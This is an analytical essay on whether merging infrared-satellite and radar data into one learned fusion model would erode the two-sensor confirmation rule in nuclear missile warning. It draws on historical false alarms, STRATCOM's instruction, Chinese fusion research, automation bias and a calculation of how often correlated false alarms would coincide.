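# Learned Sensor Fusion and the Independence of Radar and Infrared Missile Warning

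## The two-sensor rule in missile warning and the idea of a learned fusion model

Missile warning means detecting ballistic missiles soon after launch, calculating where they will land, and telling a government's leaders in time for them to act. The United States relies mainly on satellites that detect the infrared radiation from a rocket's exhaust and large ground radars that track the missile itself. American practice is to look for the same launch on both before reporting an attack with high confidence. This is called dual phenomenology, meaning confirmation by two sensor types that work on different physical principles. It is meant to prevent an optical effect, or a fault in one kind of sensor, from being mistaken for a nuclear attack.

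Engineers in many fields now build models that learn from examples how to combine data from several sensors. Such a model could take in infrared and radar data and return one answer. The radar data might then no longer act as a check on the infrared data.

### What each sensor measures

An infrared warning satellite detects a missile launch by the heat of its exhaust plume against a colder background. According to the website New Space Economy, an overhead sensor can often pick up the plume before any ground radar has a useful line of sight. The American satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, or SBIRS. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System* describes sensors in highly elliptical orbits, for detecting submarine launches near the North Pole, and in geosynchronous orbits, where a scanning sensor does the strategic missile warning. The exhaust gases and their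 temperature vary with the fuel and the motor. Analysts can use these signatures to identify a missile quickly, according to The Star's *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024).

But the satellite detects the missile's burning exhaust rather than the missile itself. The powered ascent of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) lasts several hundred seconds, according to Marsh (1985), *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a US Navy lieutenant's master's thesis that remains one of the fullest public descriptions of the American system. The vehicle that then releases the warheads produces much less thrust, and its exhaust is much harder to see.

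A radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes from solid objects, so it can track a missile even when the engine isn't burning. It measures the missile's position and velocity, from which a computer can calculate the launch point, the path, and the place and time of impact. But the radio waves travel in nearly a straight line, so the radar can't detect a missile below the horizon until it has climbed high enough.

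Because of that geometry, radar detects a missile minutes after the satellite does. On Marsh's timeline, a satellite flags a possible launch within 30 seconds and supplies a launch point and direction within about two minutes. The system takes another half minute to label the event a threat or not. Radar detection follows three to seven minutes later, or 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch. For an ICBM with a half-hour flight, this leaves a president between 14 and 21 minutes. A missile from a submarine about a thousand miles offshore might arrive in twelve minutes, which leaves 3.5 minutes for everyone's decisions together if radar detects it at 5.5 minutes, and none if detection comes at 9.5. A flatter trajectory lengthens the delay. These are working figures from 1985 for the equipment of that time, but the Earth's curvature still delays radar detection, so any model that combines the two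 sensors will face several minutes in which only one of them has data.

Radar and infrared sensors also fail in different ways. On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported missiles coming from the United States. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, its designers had tried to prevent false alarms by pointing the satellites at the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space and natural events were less likely to resemble one. Sunlight reflecting off clouds set off the alarm anyway. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack at 50-50 and judged the alarm false. Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022) gives two reasons: nobody starts a war with five missiles, and Soviet radar showed none. In the second reason, Petrov was applying dual phenomenology himself.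 However, an empty radar screen is evidence against an attack only once a real missile would have had time to appear on it.

Clouds do not fool a radar in this way, but solid objects can. On January 25, 1995, Russian warning radars detected a sounding rocket, a small research rocket, launched from Norway. *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (Podvig, 2005) recounts that Russia never officially disclosed the details, but that the alarm seems to have gone all the way up the chain of command before the military identified the rocket as harmless. The radar was working properly, and the rocket had a real plume, so an infrared satellite with a view of it might well have detected it too. Using sensors based on two physical principles protects against an instrument that registers a missile where there is none, but it does much less when the rocket is real and nobody has yet established its purpose.

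Some false alarms start outside both sensors. In one American case, a single failed computer chip caused screens to show random numbers of attacking missiles, according to PBS.

The Soviet Union accepted the two-sensor principle but could not follow it strictly. Podvig (1994) writes that satellites and radars were to form two layers "employing different physical principles", but the Soviet Union never finished the radar network and so relied more on the satellites. *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003) reports that the radars did not cover the north and north-west, and that the satellites could not detect launches from submarine patrol areas. Where one layer has a gap, it cannot confirm a missile that the other detects.

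### The American rule

The most detailed official text on the American rule is Strategic Instruction 534-16, issued in September 2011 by US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces. STRATCOM released a redacted copy to the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, in 2018. The institute's director, Hayes, describes its contents in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026) and warns that newer instructions may have replaced it.

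STRATCOM divides warning into three jobs. Detection means picking out an event, such as a launch, from background noise and the known population of satellites. The instruction's examples of noise are aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means working out whether the event threatens the United States or its interests, chiefly from where it is and where it is going. Notification means passing the result to command centres. In the case of the Norwegian rocket, detection succeeded but discrimination failed for some minutes.

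The instruction defines "warning coverage" as the system's ability to provide "dual phenomenology detection" of missiles launched from land and from submarines, and bases it on separate ratings for infrared and radar. A rating is green if the sensor type covers at least 75 per cent of a threat area, yellow if it covers at least 25 but less than 75 per cent, and red below 25. Infrared satellites alone therefore do not provide full warning coverage under this definition. For regional missile warning, STRATCOM also wants "stereo" coverage, in which two infrared satellites view the same plume from different angles. This helps to fix the missile's position in three dimensions, but it does not count as dual phenomenology detection because both satellites depend on the same physical effect.

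Marsh's account from the 1980s shows more clearly how the rule works under time pressure. He described a series of three escalating conferences, which are conference calls among command posts.

- A missile display conference begins when a possible launch appears, usually on one sensor. Duty officers check with the sensor sites whether the indication is real.
- A threat assessment conference brings in senior officers, among them the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, states either low or high confidence. High confidence requires confirmation by more than one family of sensors.
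- A missile attack conference brings in the president. As of 1985 nobody had ever called one.

Few alerts move up the ladder. From 1977 to 1983 NORAD held 999 conferences to evaluate possible threats, according to the yearly figures it gave Marsh, but only six threat assessment conferences. Telephone calls to the sensor sites, rather than radar, resolved those six. In each case the staff there, who were closest to the raw data, saw no sign of a launch on their own display.

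Accounts differ on the stage at which the second sensor comes in. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), corroboration by a second sensor triggers the threat assessment conference. In Marsh's account, that conference goes ahead without corroboration, while the officers wait and hope for radar confirmation. Marsh is also slightly inconsistent about the final stage, the missile attack conference. He reserves it for high-confidence reports in one passage, but in another the commander calls it whether confidence is high or low. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write that an American alert requires detection by at least two "different and independent sensor systems". That cannot describe the first conference in Marsh's account, and probably refers to a later stage. All three accounts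 link confirmation by separate sensors to a warning that leaders can take seriously.

The two-sensor rule governs what NORAD may report with high confidence. It does not legally bind a president, who has sole authority over nuclear use. Marsh thought any president would be reluctant to retaliate on a low-confidence report, but that a submarine attack might force one to decide whether to do so if radar had still not confirmed the launch nine minutes into the attack.

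Marsh uses *launch on warning* to mean firing some of the threatened ICBMs on a low-confidence report, without waiting for a second family of sensors, and *launch under attack* to mean firing them only after both families have confirmed the attack. In either case the missiles leave before the enemy's warheads arrive. Marsh wrote that US policy was launch under attack, not launch on warning. Barrett and colleagues keep these definitions, but their model assumes that both the United States and Russia require two sensor families in calm periods and only one in a crisis. They acknowledge a debate about actual practice. If the assumption is right, leaders stop requiring confirmation from a second sensor family just when they are readiest to believe the first. Many writers use the two terms more loosely. The National Security Archive (2019), for instance, treats both as names for a prompt-launch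 approach that successive administrations have kept.

### What a learned fusion model is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam". A classifier for missile warning would take in sensor readings and return "attack" or "no attack".

People can write a classifier by hand as a list of rules, or they can train one. To train one, they collect training data, which are past examples labeled with the right answers, and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the right ones as closely as possible.

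The program is often a neural network. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer of units. A network may have millions of weights, which start at random values and are set by training. The training procedure runs some examples through the network, measures the error (the gap between the output and the right answer), and calculates whether raising each weight slightly would make the error larger or smaller. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody gives the network a definition of a missile, so if every launch in the training data happened under a clear sky, the network may learn to treat a clear sky as evidence of a launch.

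The output is usually a score, for example between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the system raises an alarm. In an invented example, a network scores 100 recordings of launches and 1,000 recordings without a launch. With the threshold at 0.5, it makes 2 missed detections and 20 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces the false alarms to 1 but increases the missed detections to 15.

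STRATCOM acknowledges the same trade-off. In text quoted by Hayes, it describes the relation between doing the warning job and the rate of "anomalous" reports as adjustable, but says the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". Commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed in regional warning, where flight times are short, but want unambiguous reports for strategic warning. Marsh goes further and states that nobody can lower the chance of a missed attack without raising the chance of a false alarm, or the reverse. (Marsh calls these Type I and Type II errors respectively, which reverses the usual labels in signal detection.) Marsh's claim is true of a single detector with fixed data, where only the threshold can move. New information can reduce both errors at once, which is a large part of the reason for having a second sensor.

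Now suppose that one network receives both kinds of data. Each training example becomes a pair, an infrared recording and a radar recording of the same event, with a single right answer attached. Part of the network processes the infrared data and part the radar data, and further layers mix the two and produce one score. Write x for the infrared data, z for the radar data and w for all the weights together. The score is then

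s = f(x, z; w)

and training looks for the w that makes the total error of s as small as possible over all the examples. This is joint training, and the result is a learned fusion model. Two separate detectors would instead have two scores, g(x; u) and h(z; v), each with its own weights and its own error to reduce. The difference matters. With separate detectors, the radar network has to get the answer right from radar data. In joint training only the combined answer counts, and no term in the error depends on how well the radar data would have done alone.

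The training examples would be lopsided. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that runs the infrared satellites, and hundreds a day during recent wars. Infrared recordings of launches are therefore plentiful. But the big warning radars are in places like Greenland, Alaska and Massachusetts, where they cannot track a short-range missile in the Middle East. Launches recorded by both sensors must be much rarer, and there are no recordings of a nuclear missile attack on North America. Anyone training such a model would have to rely on tests, space launches and simulation.

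It is not publicly known whether anyone is building a learned fusion model for missile warning. Saltini and colleagues expect that warning systems "will harness AI-driven fusion" to cut false positives and confirm threats faster. They infer this from official statements, since much of the system is classified. The statements do support the inference. In 2025 STRATCOM's commander, General Anthony Cotton, called AI "central" to modernising nuclear command and control, including collecting and processing data, but insisted that humans would keep the final say over nuclear use.

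Decades ago, the system Marsh described tried to combine reports automatically into one message when several satellites detected the same launch. Those reports all came from one type of sensor. People received infrared and radar reports separately and compared them, and launch under attack depended on a decision maker being able to see the same launch "on two separate systems". A learned fusion model would make that comparison within its weights and output a single score, so critics can argue that it replaces two separate reports with one judgment.

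If one trained model takes in both infrared and radar data and outputs a single decision, is the radar still a check on the satellites? If not, would it be enough to keep a separate detector for each sensor and combine only their decisions?

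## The argument that a fused model becomes a single judge

The case against a learned fusion model has four premises.

1. A second sensor protects against a false alarm only so far as its errors are independent of the first sensor's errors.
2. Joint training gives the infrared and radar streams shared causes of error.
3. A fused verdict hides which sensor supports it.
4. Under time pressure, operators will act on the verdict instead of checking each sensor.

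If all four hold, a warning system with two kinds of sensor gives its commanders one judgment, and the radar no longer acts as a check on the satellites.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, because there would be no point in consulting the radar if it reported a missile every time sunlight fooled a satellite. Premise 2 is a claim about engineering. In a jointly trained network, the same examples, labels and error measure shape both the part that handles infrared data and the part that handles radar data. If somebody labeled a batch of space launches as attacks, training would adjust both parts to fit the mistake. How strongly the shared training affects both parts in practice depends partly on where the network combines the two data streams. Premise 3 is about what the model's output leaves out, and premise 4 is about people.

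Refuting one premise may not be enough to save the radar's role. Suppose engineers kept the two streams' errors entirely separate inside the network, so that premise 2 was false. A duty officer who saw only a score of 0.97 would still not know whether the radar data had raised or lowered it. Now suppose premise 2 is true, but the officer also has an ordinary radar display and time to look at it. The officer would then have the score in addition to the old check.

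The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds. Officers would lose the chance to notice that the radar and the satellites disagree, but one judgment drawn from both sensors may well be more accurate than a judgment drawn from either alone, and it might even produce fewer false alarms than today's arrangement.

### An assessment of China

Richter and Tom (2026) apply much of this argument to China in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, published in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*. They ask whether China requires two types of sensor to confirm an incoming attack before it would retaliate. China has the equipment for this check, known as dual phenomenology, because it has built both large warning radars and infrared satellites, but they doubt that it has a rule requiring the check.

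They argue that officers in a command centre can guard against the failure of one sensor type only if they can tell which type each piece of data came from. Chinese engineers, however, are working on systems that combine many measured characteristics of a target from many sensors, often by machine learning. Fused verdicts, they write, "can erode the ability to trace detections back to distinct sensor modalities", which is premise 3. They also hold a cautious form of premise 4, that operators with a missile on its way "may choose to rely on a high-confidence fused verdict" rather than wait for two separate systems to agree. They do not argue for premise 2, that joint training links the two sensors' errors, so that claim needs its own evidence even if they are right about China.

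Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, keep a system working when a sensor fails, and speed up detection. They say dual phenomenology gives up some of these advantages in return for a second, distinct way of identifying a missile. They also concede that fusing data does not show that China lacks a two-sensor requirement.

They think it probably does, mostly because Chinese military writing emphasizes speed so heavily. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, treats rapid response as essential and hardly mentions false alarms. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that Chinese writers worried mainly about missed detections, unlike American military analysts. More recently, the director of an office at a Rocket Force research academy won praise for removing security measures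 that slowed command and control. Chinese researchers do write about false alarms, but they tend to propose technical fixes, such as combining several scans before declaring a detection or studying what triggers false detections by infrared satellites. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to help tell real alarms from false ones.

This is decent evidence about priorities but rather weak evidence about the rule, because engineering journals publish engineering, and a rule about what an officer must see before reporting an attack belongs in a classified instruction. The American instruction became public only when STRATCOM released a redacted copy. Someone who read only American papers on sensor fusion might conclude that the United States had no such rule either. The paper's summary states that China "likely lacks dual phenomenology safeguards", but its conclusion that nobody can assess the matter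 with high confidence fits the evidence better.

They name three indicators that would suggest the two-sensor rule survives:

- Fused outputs play only an advisory or supporting role and do not form the basis for nuclear use.
- Separate algorithms assess the data from each type of sensor.
- Leaders and political writers talk more about the risk of false alarms in strategic warning.

They report that few of these indicators currently appear in Chinese journals or discussions. Some of the indicators are more useful than others. If fused outputs were only advisory, officers would probably still be looking at the separate sensors, and separate algorithms would give them separate results to look at. Political discussion is much weaker evidence, because leaders could debate false alarms at length while their officers relied on a single fused score.

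### What the Chinese papers fuse

Richter and Tom cite three studies of fused missile recognition by authors affiliated with the Chinese military. In one, Xue Guibin and colleagues, who are associated with the Korla Missile Test Complex in Xinjiang, aim to make detection faster and more automatic. The other two come from overlapping teams and use the same kind of neural network. Richter and Tom do not say which sensors any of the three studies combines. This omission is serious because the worry about dual phenomenology arises only if a model merges infrared with radar.

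The earlier of the two neural-network papers, *TemporalSpatial Sequential Fusion Recognition Method of Ballistic Missile Target* (2017), is by Li, Zhou and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan. They built a fuzzy neural network, which treats membership of a category as a matter of degree. It takes several features from several sensors and produces a fused result. The method then fuses that result with the next moment's result, compares the outcome with a threshold, and repeats until the outcome passes the threshold and the system makes a decision. This closely matches the single judge that critics have in mind. But the abstract doesn't specify the type of sensor, and the references include a book on radar target recognition and a paper on combining several radars, so the sensors could all be radars.

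Two years earlier, three of the same researchers had used a more varied set of sources. In *A new method of ballistic mission target recognition* (2015), Li, Zhou and Lin simulated two radars, a friend-or-foe identification system, a receiver for electronic emissions and a photoelectric sensor. Each source divides its belief among "warhead", "decoy" and "other", and a fixed mathematical rule combines the five. The system doesn't learn from examples, but its numbers still illustrate premise 3 well.

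| | Belief in "warhead" from the five sources | Combined belief in "warhead" |
|---|---|---|
| All five lean towards "warhead" | 0.50, 0.90, 0.55, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.98 |
| The second source changes to "decoy" | 0.50, 0, 0.55, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.97 |

In the second case, one source puts 0.90 of its belief on "decoy" and none on "warhead", yet the combined figure barely changes. This is because the method uses a store of expert knowledge to resolve the conflict, replacing that source's 0 for "warhead" with 0.75 before the final combination. An officer who saw only 0.98 or 0.97 could not tell whether the sources agreed or contradicted each other. The researchers count the stability of the combined figure as a success. They assume that most sensors are right at any moment and that an outlier probably reflects enemy disguise or jamming. With only two sensor types there is no majority, and the sensor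 that disagrees may be right.

In the 2015 paper, "target recognition" means picking out the real warhead from a cloud of decoys and debris, which matters for shooting it down. By that stage somebody has already decided that a missile is in flight. If the 2017 paper addresses the same problem, as its title suggests, it is evidence about missile defence more than about the decision to report an attack.

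The word "multi-sensor" does not guarantee two physical principles either. *Infrared multi-sensor fusion recognition method based on ISVM-DS*, another Chinese paper on warheads and decoys, combines sensors that work in several infrared bands, without radar. *MFA-Net*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), does describe a network that joins radar and infrared, but its targets are anti-ship missiles. Separate branches extract features from radar, infrared and electronic-emission data, and another mechanism weights and merges them. Zhang and colleagues grade the network on a single index that combines accuracy, resistance to jamming and speed. The index does not measure whether the radar branch would have been right by itself. So Chinese engineers can clearly build the kind of model that premise 2 describes, but none of this work establishes that they have built one for nuclear warning.

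### Whether operators would defer to the verdict

*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates premise 4 with a fictional missile warning operator, Technical Sergeant Jack Nichols, who works at Buckley in 2028. He has always checked alerts against his sensor's settings and raw data, but new machine-learning tools have made the raw data inaccessible to him. One day the system identifies an incoming missile. He has less than two minutes to evaluate and report the warning, and he has no way to find out whether someone has hacked the system or whether its training data was flawed.

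The authors expect operators in this position to show automation bias, a tendency to trust an automated system's output too much. They think the bias gets worse as people move further from the original data. They add that because attacks almost never happen, a warning algorithm will be right nearly all the time by returning "no attack", and its users will come to think it more accurate than it is. This is correct. Even a program that returned "no attack" whatever its sensors detected would have a perfect record on nuclear attacks against the United States so far, and that record would be no reason to believe a different program the first time it returned "attack".

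Falcone and colleagues report no experiment, however, and their scenario is not strictly about fusion. Nichols loses access to raw data, which could also happen if each sensor had its own classifier.

Research from other settings gives the premise some support. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists. Participants noted a considerable literature on people's readiness to assume that machine outputs are more reliable than human ones, and to follow machine instructions despite obvious reasons not to. They also agreed that psychologists need to study further how people respond to different ways of presenting information, with or without AI. The tendency seems well established, but the workshop's findings don't include a figure for how strong it would be in a trained warning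 crew with two minutes to report.

Officers have not always deferred to warning systems. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, quotes Petrov's recollection that the satellites reported missiles "with the highest degree of certainty". Petrov called the alarm false anyway, and NORAD's officers dismissed the alarms behind all six of their threat assessment conferences. But Petrov could check the alarm against the empty Soviet radar screens, and NORAD could telephone the sensor sites. If a fused model had absorbed the radar data and returned one score, Petrov would have had one less reason to doubt it. Premise 3 therefore provides much of the support for premise 4, because operators are most likely to rely on the verdict when they can see nothing else. It is also unsafe to assume that other officers would act as Petrov did, since,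 as Sankaran stresses, he set protocol aside.

Leaders higher up the chain of command already depend on other people's summaries. Sankaran cites the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the existing system leaves the decision-maker little to do except endorse what the machines report. Garwin was describing a system with two sensor types and no learned fusion model. Presidents have never had much of the room for judgment that such a model might take away from the operator.

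Sankaran proposes the opposite use of AI, an algorithm that looks for evidence that an alert is false and learns from past false alarms. The known cases are few and had very different causes, including sunlit clouds and a failed chip, so it is unclear how much the algorithm could learn from them. Falcone and colleagues would instead reduce the time pressure. Under the "decide under attack" policy they favour, a president could issue a delayed order to retaliate and cancel it if the warning proved false. Nichols could then report the alert first and verify it afterwards. This would weaken premise 4 whatever software he was using. It would weaken premise 3 less, because extra minutes are of limited use to an operator who still cannot see the radar data separately.

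### What governments have disclosed about learned models

The automation publicly known to be used in missile warning follows rules that people wrote. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that warning systems use rule-based AI to identify a launch and its trajectory, then send the result to human operators for validation. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the United States uses "classic" AI, meaning programmed rules, to fuse data from several command centres for tactical early warning, and that the country is probably exploring machine learning. Fusion is therefore already in use, but whether a trained model will replace the rules is an open question.

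Mishra and Reiner list NORAD's Pathfinder, which is already in use, among their examples of machine learning. It fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a common operating picture, a shared display that helps operators assess threats faster. Their description does not establish that Pathfinder also merges infrared satellite data with warning-radar data to decide whether a ballistic missile is on its way.

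The rest of the American record is mostly plans. Trevithick (2025), in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, reports on a panel where Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command insisted that AI must be part of the next nuclear command system, mainly for its speed. The panel described uses such as choosing secure routes for messages and predicting maintenance needs. Nobody Trevithick quotes proposed merging infrared and radar data into one score.

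The plan closest to a learned fusion model appears in *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026). (Peter Hays of George Washington University is not the Hayes who analysed STRATCOM's instruction.) Hays writes that the military is already exploring AI to improve sensor integration and to tell real threats from space debris or solar reflections. He also warns that automated speed may bypass the sensors needed to corroborate a first indication. He compares this to 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. He says that as of January 2026 the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command.

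Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general, goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He sees no evidence that any nuclear state even intends to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command systems. This is hard to reconcile with the rule-based AI already in use, unless "AI" means only newer, trained models. American statements of intent are a problem for his claim under any definition. In its 2025 posture statement, quoted by Mishra and Reiner, STRATCOM looks for ways to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". A more defensible claim would be that no government has publicly confirmed using a trained model to decide whether a nuclear attack is under way. For China, Richter and Tom found research papers and optimism but identified no deployed fusion model.

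The workshop participants classed early warning as a low-stakes use of AI. They seem to have had the present rule-based systems in mind, because they were more worried about AI outputs that support rapid decisions and that nobody can validate. A fused attack verdict that left only minutes to decide would fit that description.

### Pledges of human control

Governments have said much more about who may order a launch. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. According to Shanahan, that agreement is not binding. In a 2022 United Nations working paper that does not mention AI, France, Britain and the United States promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. American diplomats put similar words into a draft declaration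 on military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists says that four of the five major nuclear states have made such political statements, but finds no agreement on what they mean in practice.

These pledges do not require the sensors to be independent. A state could abandon dual phenomenology and still honour all of them, because human control is kept when a duty officer passes on a single fused score and a president reads it and decides whether to launch. An automatic launch system, which the pledges would forbid, could still require both sensors to detect a missile.

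The 2022 text covers warning to some extent, because it includes the word "informing" and sensor reports inform the decision. STRATCOM uses the same word in its promise to keep a human "in the loop". But a human could be involved by comparing two reports or merely by approving one. At the 2025 panel, Trevithick reports, Neuman said the human's job was to make sure "that the data that's being transmitted is exactly right". To do that with a fused output, the officer would need access to the infrared and radar data behind it, and none of the pledges includes that access. The US Congress came a little closer in its defence authorisation act for 2025, which states that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". One could argue that the two-sensor rule is such a safeguard, though the passage Hays quotes gives other examples, namely the functioning of weapons, the validation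 of messages from command authorities, and the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a launch order.

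## What independence between two sensors means and what it protects against

Premise 1 in the case against a learned fusion model is that a second sensor's value depends on its errors being independent of the first sensor's. But people who call radar and infrared warning "independent" can mean at least four different things, and a warning system can be independent in any one of these senses without the others.

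### Four kinds of independence

*Different physics* means that the sensors respond to different physical effects, as infrared satellites and radars do. But if an infrared satellite and a radar send their data through the same computer, a fault in that computer can put a false missile into both sets of data at once.

*Conditional independence of errors* is a statistical property. It holds if, when no attack is under way, a false alarm from one sensor makes a false alarm from the other neither more nor less likely. The same must hold for missed detections during a real attack. Two identical infrared detectors with the same crew could have this property if their false alarms came only from random noise in each one's electronics. They could still share a cause of failure. For example, an engineer who set both thresholds too low might double both false-alarm rates, but the alarms would still occur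 independently of each other.

*Separate causes of failure* means that no single fault or event can make both sensors fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Sensors that meet this condition can still have correlated false alarms. Suppose two infrared satellites come from different manufacturers and have separate power, software and radio links. Sunlight tends to cause false alarms in one every September, and technicians recalibrate the other every September, which tends to cause false alarms in it too. No single event disturbs both satellites, but an alarm from one makes an alarm from the other more likely.

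*Separate chains of assessment* means that different people or programs reach a judgment before anybody compares the results. This is possible even with one sensor. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) report from their investigation that warning satellites and the coastal Pave Paws radars sent data directly to all four main command posts. NORAD, one of the four, also sent the other three its own analysis of any submarine missile attack, so duty officers there could compare two computations. But if sunlight on clouds had caused a false satellite detection, both computations would have started from the same wrong data.

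Dual phenomenology means only that the two sensors rely on different physics. The second sensor's usefulness as a check also depends on the other three kinds of independence.

### How often two false alarms coincide

Let p be the probability that the infrared detector gives a false alarm in a given hour, and q the same probability for the radar. The probability that both give one in the same hour is

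P(both) = pq + C

where C is the covariance, the amount by which joint false alarms exceed what the separate rates would predict. The formula is true by definition. If the errors are conditionally independent, C is zero and the two rates simply multiply. If false alarms on one sensor tend to come when the other is quiet, C is negative.

Because false alarms are rare, pq is tiny and even a small covariance can swamp it. Suppose each detector gives a false alarm in one hour out of 1,000. With independent errors, both do so in one hour out of a million. If C is 0.0001, they do so in 101 hours out of a million, about a hundred times as often. Yet the correlation between the two is only 0.1, on a scale where 1 means that they always coincide. (Statisticians have several other indices of such dependence.)

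Marsh made an estimate of this kind in 1985, assuming independence. Marsh took a rate of one false alarm a year from NORAD's six threat assessment conferences, though the figures cover seven years, so the true rate was slightly lower. If a president were willing to retaliate on the report of one sensor family, a single false alarm could start a war, and the expected time until that happened could be as short as a year. Marsh treated a year as the minimum because the alarm would still have to last long enough to convince the president.

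Marsh then asked how long the wait would be if both sensor families had to raise a false alarm. Marsh set aside the last three minutes of an ICBM's half-hour flight for carrying out a launch order, so the second false alarm had to come within 27 minutes of the first. If false alarms arrive at random at an average rate λ, the probability that the next one comes within a time k is

1 − e^(−λk) ≈ λk

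With λ at one per year and k at 27 minutes, this is 27/525,600, or about 0.00005. One false alarm in 19,467 would be followed by another within 27 minutes, so at one false alarm a year, the expected wait for such a pair is 19,467 years. For a submarine attack, with a window of nine minutes, it is 58,400 years.

These waits are also minimums. The rate of one a year covers both sensor families together, so some of the close pairs would come from the same family. If infrared and radar each produced half of the false alarms, only half of the close pairs would involve both, and the wait would double to about 39,000 years. The two false alarms would also have to indicate roughly the same origin and destination for the missiles.

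Marsh's calculation has no term for a cause that sets off both channels at once. The extension here adds one, but neither it nor its figures are Marsh's. Let b be the fraction of false alarms in which a shared cause sets off both channels. Joint false alarms then occur at a rate of λ(λk + b), where λk accounts for chance coincidence.

| Share of false alarms that strike both channels | Expected wait for a joint false alarm |
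|---|---|
| None | 19,467 years |
| 1 in 19,467 | about 9,700 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 950 years |
| 1 in 100 | about 100 years |
| 1 in 10 | about 10 years |

Shared causes produce more simultaneous false alarms than coincidence does once they account for more than about one false alarm in 19,500. Nobody could confirm from operating experience that the true share is lower, because at one false alarm a year it would take many thousands of years to collect enough of them. Anyone who quotes Marsh's 19,467 years is therefore assuming, without being able to check, that shared causes are rarer than this.

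### Faults between the sensors and the officers

Declassified papers give the causes of five of the six conferences that Marsh counted. The first item below comes from *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978), a note by a White House military assistant, and the rest come from Hart and Goldwater.

- June 21, 1978: a computer mistake in the system of a warning radar in North Dakota.
- October 3, 1979: a radar at Mount Hebo picked up an old rocket body in a low, decaying orbit and generated a false launch report.
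- November 9, 1979: simulated attack data got into NORAD's live computer system.
- March 15, 1980: the Soviet Union launched real missiles in a training exercise.
- June 3, 1980: a chip failed in NORAD's communications equipment.

None of the five started with an infrared satellite error, so Marsh's rate is very weak evidence of how often infrared and radar errors would coincide.

The false alarm at Mount Hebo is the kind of error that a sensor using a second physical principle can catch. A dead rocket body reflects radio waves but has no burning motor for an infrared satellite to detect. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the alarm left Odom wondering how to use the four or five minutes before the missile would strike.

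On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, all showed a large Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a later account by Robert Gates, a former White House staff member. In that account, Odom telephoned the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report some 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom rang again with the news that no other warning system had detected a launch.

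Many accounts blame a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The Archive calls this a distortion, because software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow transferred its simulated attack to the live display. But NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force's chief of staff that tests could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether human error, computer error or both had caused it.

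The fault of June 3, 1980 was even further from the sensors. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These messages had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and a failing chip turned some of the zeros into 2s. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles and then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD's own screen never showed the false numbers, because its data arrived by another route.

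Using sensors based on different physics could not have prevented either alarm, because no sensor had made an error. The false missiles entered the data after it left the sensors, where a fault could just as easily have produced false infrared and radar reports together. Barrett makes the general point in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that corroboration by a second sensor does not screen out false alarms that arise outside both sensor systems.

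Officers could recognise both alarms as false because they had a separate way to check the sensors. In 1979 staff at the radar sites told the warning centre that they saw no attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. In 1980 the officers' display boards showed direct indications from the sensors beside the computer's output. Brown wrote that officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because there were no such indications of an attack. They also noticed that different command posts were receiving different numbers and that the supposed attack followed no logical pattern.

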